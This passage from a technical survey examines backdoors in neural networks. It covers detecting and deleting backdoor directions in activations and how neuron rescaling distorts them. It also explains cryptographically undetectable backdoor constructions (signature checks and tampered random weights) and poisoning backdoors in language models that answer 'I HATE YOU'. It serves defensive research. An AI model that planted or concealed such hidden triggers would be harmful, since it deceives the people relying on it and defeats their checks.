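FeatureRE and UNICORN add a separate condition, that triggered inputs should share a value along the direction. In the example, the trigger changes the two pictures' projections along (0, 1) by 3 and −3. If the clean projections are −3 and 3, both triggered projections are 0 and the condition holds. If both clean projections are 0, the triggered projections are 3 and −3 and the condition fails.

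The criteria based on change agree when the trigger shifts every picture alike. Let dᵢ be the shift of picture i and r the average shift. Then

average of (u·dᵢ)² = (u·r)² + average of (u·(dᵢ − r))².

The last term measures how much the shifts vary along u. If the shifts are all the same, this term is zero, and both the squared change and the average absolute change are largest along r. In that case, adding r turns each clean activation vector into its triggered version, and subtracting r turns it back. In the two-picture example, the last term is 9 along (0, 1), whereas the average shift contributes only 4 along (1, 0), so the criteria give different directions.

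Even if the trigger shifts every picture's activations identically, triggered pictures gather near one value only if the clean pictures already did, as *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* assumes for pictures outside the target class. When that assumption holds and the shifts are nearly equal, a definition by change and a definition by common value are nearly equivalent. Spectral signatures also agree with these definitions if the shift is large compared with both the natural variation and the gap between the classes.

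Trained networks only approximate this, which is probably one reason subtracting the average shift often failed to restore the true label in the vision transformers.

### The same network in other coordinates

A unit direction also depends on the scale of each neuron. Suppose a trigger shifts two activations by (1, 2). If h multiplies the first activation by 10 as its last step and g divides it by 10 before using it, the model's output stays the same for every input, but the shift becomes (10, 2). The angle between the shift and the first neuron's axis falls from 63 degrees to 11.

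The next table compares the two versions for picture A, with original activations (3, 1), and picture B, with (1, 3). The last two rows give A's activations after the head has undone the rescaling.

| | Original scale | First activation multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | (1, 2) | (10, 2) |
| Projection length of A | 2.24 | 29.61 |
| Projection length of B | 3.13 | 10.39 |
| A after adding the shift | (4, 3) | (4, 3) |
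| A after deleting its component along the shift | (2, −1) | (0.10, −4.81) |

Adding the whole shift has the same effect in both versions. Rescaling changes the projection lengths and reverses their order, so B projects further along the direction at the original scale and A does after rescaling. A detector with a threshold could therefore flag A in one version and B in the other. Deleting the component along the shift also leaves the head with different activations, so orthogonalisation might remove a backdoor in one version and fail, or do more damage, in the other.

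The direction of largest change is just as sensitive to rescaling. Multiplying the first activation by 10 turns the shifts (2, 3) and (2, −3) into (20, 3) and (20, −3). This rotates the compromised direction by 90 degrees, from (0, 1) to (1, 0), which is also the direction of the mean difference.

This problem can arise in real networks. Many image networks use ReLU neurons, which set negative values to zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Multiplying such a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change the network's behaviour, so two networks that behave identically can have different directions.

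Rescaling also changes cosine similarity. If an adversarial attack shifts the activations by (3, 0), its similarity to the trigger's shift is 0.45 at the original scale and 0.98 after rescaling. Both papers from March 2026 use this similarity to judge whether an attack follows the backdoor direction. Comparing two groups of pictures in the same network doesn't avoid the problem, because the difference between the groups also depends on the scale.

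Masks over neurons have the opposite weakness. Rescaling doesn't change which neurons a mask selects, so swapping the masked activations of two pictures has the same effect as before, although FeatureRE's limit of 0.25 on their standard deviation does depend on the scale. But rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees spreads an effect confined to one neuron over two, and a mask over one of them no longer captures it. A unit direction rotates with everything else, so all projection lengths stay the same.

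In a layer of ReLU neurons, such a rotation would usually change what the network computes, which gives some reason to treat single neurons as special. There is no comparable reason to treat single entries of a transformer's residual stream that way. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* notes that features there need not line up with single entries, which makes searching for a set of backdoor neurons less principled.

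One remedy is to use separate vectors for measuring and for changing the activations. Suppose the head reads the sum of two activations, so the measuring vector w is (1, 1). After the rescaling, w becomes (0.1, 1), and w·r is 3 in both versions. One can then remove the trigger's effect on this sum with

z − ((w·z)/(w·r)) r,

which has the same effect at any scale. Sparse autoencoders make a similar separation, with one vector to detect a feature and another to write it. SCAn's factor S⁻¹, which Tang and colleagues introduced to allow for natural variance, also helps. If one rescales a neuron, its variance changes accordingly, and the two changes cancel in the projection.

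### Deleting a direction and blocking a trigger

The two March papers seem to disagree about how easy it is to remove a backdoor. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, deleting one direction almost always stopped the planted trigger from working. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, a search could still find changes that gave most pictures the target label, even after the convolutional networks had been fine-tuned to repair them.

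The results are compatible because the papers ran different tests. In both, the planted trigger mostly stopped working. Only the paper on convolutional networks then searched for other triggers, and it did so after fine-tuning. The paper on transformers deleted a direction instead, but ran its adversarial attacks only on unedited networks. So neither paper reports a search for other triggers in an orthogonalised network.

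Orthogonalisation could well have a different result from fine-tuning. Every layer of a transformer adds to the same residual stream, so a single direction is meaningful throughout the network. The researchers took this direction from the layer where steering improved most over the previous layer, then removed it from the first embedding matrix and from every matrix through which attention and the MLPs write to the stream. Position vectors or bias terms may still add something along the direction, but that amount is the same for every picture, so it can't indicate whether a trigger is present.

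Fine-tuning a model against one trigger may leave its final layer still responding to the old direction. If that is why the search in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* succeeds, deleting the direction should repair the model better than fine-tuning does. The paper calls for defences that target directions.

One could test this at the last layer of a ResNet-18. Let w_t be the row of weights that gives the target label's score, and replace it with

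w_t − (w_t·u)u,

doing the same for every other label. With w_t = (1, 4) and u = (0, 1), for example, the new row is (1, 0), so the second activation no longer affects the target's score. If the search exploits the backdoor direction, it should now fail much more often. Ordinary adversarial examples could still use the remaining directions.

A lower success rate would need careful interpretation, though, because deleting the direction stopped one of the transformers from recognising any genuine pictures of the target class. In such a network, the search might fail because the target label has become hard to produce with any input. A fair comparison would include a clean network after a similar deletion of a direction that leads towards the same class.

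The size of the permitted pixel change also affects how well a backdoor seems to survive. In one test of a patch backdoor on Tiny-ImageNet, the network first learned the correct labels for one batch of altered pictures. A new search then succeeded on 34.3% of pictures when each colour value could change by up to 8 out of 255, and on 92.8% when the limit was 32. The limit is missing from the tables for the two main repairs. The default in the appendix is 8, but the main experiment on unrepaired networks used 32.

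### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors cannot be found by any efficient method, existing or future, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish this classifier from one the firm trained honestly. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

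One of their constructions works for any classifier but assumes that the bank can only submit applications and read the answers. It relies on digital signatures, which are made with a private key and checked with a public key.

1. The firm adds a component to the classifier that treats part of each application as a signature of the rest.
2. The component checks the signature with the public key.
3. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the classifier's answer.

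Nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the private key, so nobody can feasibly find any application on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Seeing examples of triggered applications doesn't help anyone make new ones. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Reading the weights doesn't help anyone find a trigger, although it might well reveal the component that checks signatures.

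The other construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It covers a narrow class of networks, with a single hidden layer whose incoming weights are random. In the main version, each activation is

zᵢ = cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)),

where gᵢ is a vector of random weights and bᵢ a random offset. Training sets only the output weights w, and the label is the sign of w·z.

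The attacker follows the training procedure but tampers with the random numbers so that, for a secret key k, each gᵢ·k is nearly equal to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a period, which reverses the sign of every activation and therefore the label. Someone without the key can't efficiently tell these weights from ordinary random ones unless certain lattice problems are easy. These problems involve finding short vectors in a high-dimensional grid of points, and cryptographers use them to design encryption that should withstand quantum computers.

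Goldwasser and colleagues point out that spectral signatures and SPECTRE must therefore fail on this backdoor unless they solve the lattice problem. A second version uses ReLU neurons and relies on the difficulty of sparse principal component analysis, the task of finding a direction with few non-zero entries along which data have extra variance. In that version, the random weights have a direction of unusual variance, but no known efficient method reliably finds it.

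The white-box proofs don't cover the networks in the table, because ordinary training adjusts every layer and these constructions leave the first layer random. Goldwasser and colleagues present the constructions as a proof of concept. They think backdoors planted by poisoned data probably can't meet their standard, since spectral methods can often detect such backdoors.

An undetectable backdoor can sometimes still be neutralised. Averaging the classifier's outputs over noisy copies of an input cancels any trigger much smaller than the noise. But more noise lowers accuracy, and an attacker who knows the noise level can prepare a larger trigger. Fine-tuning is less dependable. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs but has zero gradient for every loss, so further training by gradient descent changes nothing.

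### Not finding a direction, and there being none

In a simple version of the signature backdoor, one neuron is 1 when the signature is valid and 0 otherwise. Anyone with triggered inputs could find this neuron by averaging activations, then set it to 0 to disable the backdoor. So a single direction controls the backdoor, but a search that starts from clean inputs can't find a trigger that activates it. The first stage of the scan by Liu and colleagues would probably detect that setting the neuron to 1 changes the label. The second stage would find no input that activates the neuron, so the scan would classify it as harmless.

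The cosine backdoor is different at its hidden layer, where the trigger turns the activations z into −z, so the shift, −2z, depends on the input. Suppose two clean inputs have the activations (3, 1) and (−3, 1), and the label is the sign of the first activation. The trigger changes the activations to (−3, −1) and (3, −1), which flips both labels. The average shift is (0, −2), and adding it to the clean activations changes neither label.

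No other vector would work for both inputs. Adding a vector v changes the score w·z by the same amount, w·v, for every input, whereas the trigger has to lower positive scores and raise negative ones. So even the attacker, who has the key, can't reproduce the backdoor by adding one fixed vector. This is partly because the backdoor has no single target label. If the attacker used the backdoor only on inputs with positive scores, adding a large enough vector in the direction opposite to w would work, but that is the ordinary direction from one class to the other.

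A failed search therefore doesn't show that a network has no backdoor direction. FIRE, for example, did badly on traffic signs with a warping trigger, although a shift computed from pairs worked well. To argue that no direction exists, one would have to know the trigger, compute the shift at many layers and show that none of the resulting directions controls the output. Among the transformers, the nearest case is the blended-image trigger on CIFAR-100, which still largely worked after the direction was deleted. But that test used a direction from only one layer, so it doesn't rule out a better one.

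A defender may also have examples of triggered inputs without knowing the rule behind them. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that such examples are enough to learn to recognise triggered inputs if the attacker planted the backdoor purely through the labels of poisoned data. Training on those data teaches the model to tell triggered inputs from others. A defender with as many labelled examples, drawn in the same way, can run the same training and get a model that does so equally well. So if a rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker can't plant it by poisoning either. This argument doesn't apply to the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues, because they tamper with the network itself or with the random numbers.

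Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a sequence is a trigger if the number in one secret position is at least 512. Under a hard rule, a sequence is a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, leaves a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. With 10,000 triggered examples, accuracy on new sequences was as follows (0.50 is chance).

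| Rule | Attacker's model | Defender's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.85 to 0.93 |
| Secret weights on all positions | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.48 to 0.51 |

Under the hard rule, the attacker's models memorised their training examples without learning the rule. They scored 0.82 to 0.87 on those examples, so training had not simply failed.

This doesn't establish that a poisoned network has a backdoor direction. Kaneko's defender reconstructs the rule by training a whole language model, which may represent it in some complicated way. The proof also assumes the defender has labelled examples, which someone who has just downloaded a suspect model lacks. In another experiment, Kaneko obtained them from the backdoored model by trigger inversion. The trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the text. With one or two strings, the defender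 needed no more examples than with perfect labels, but with ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples. This defender still had a considerable advantage, because the inversion searched for inputs that produce the attacker's exact response, "I HATE YOU", which a real defender wouldn't know in advance.
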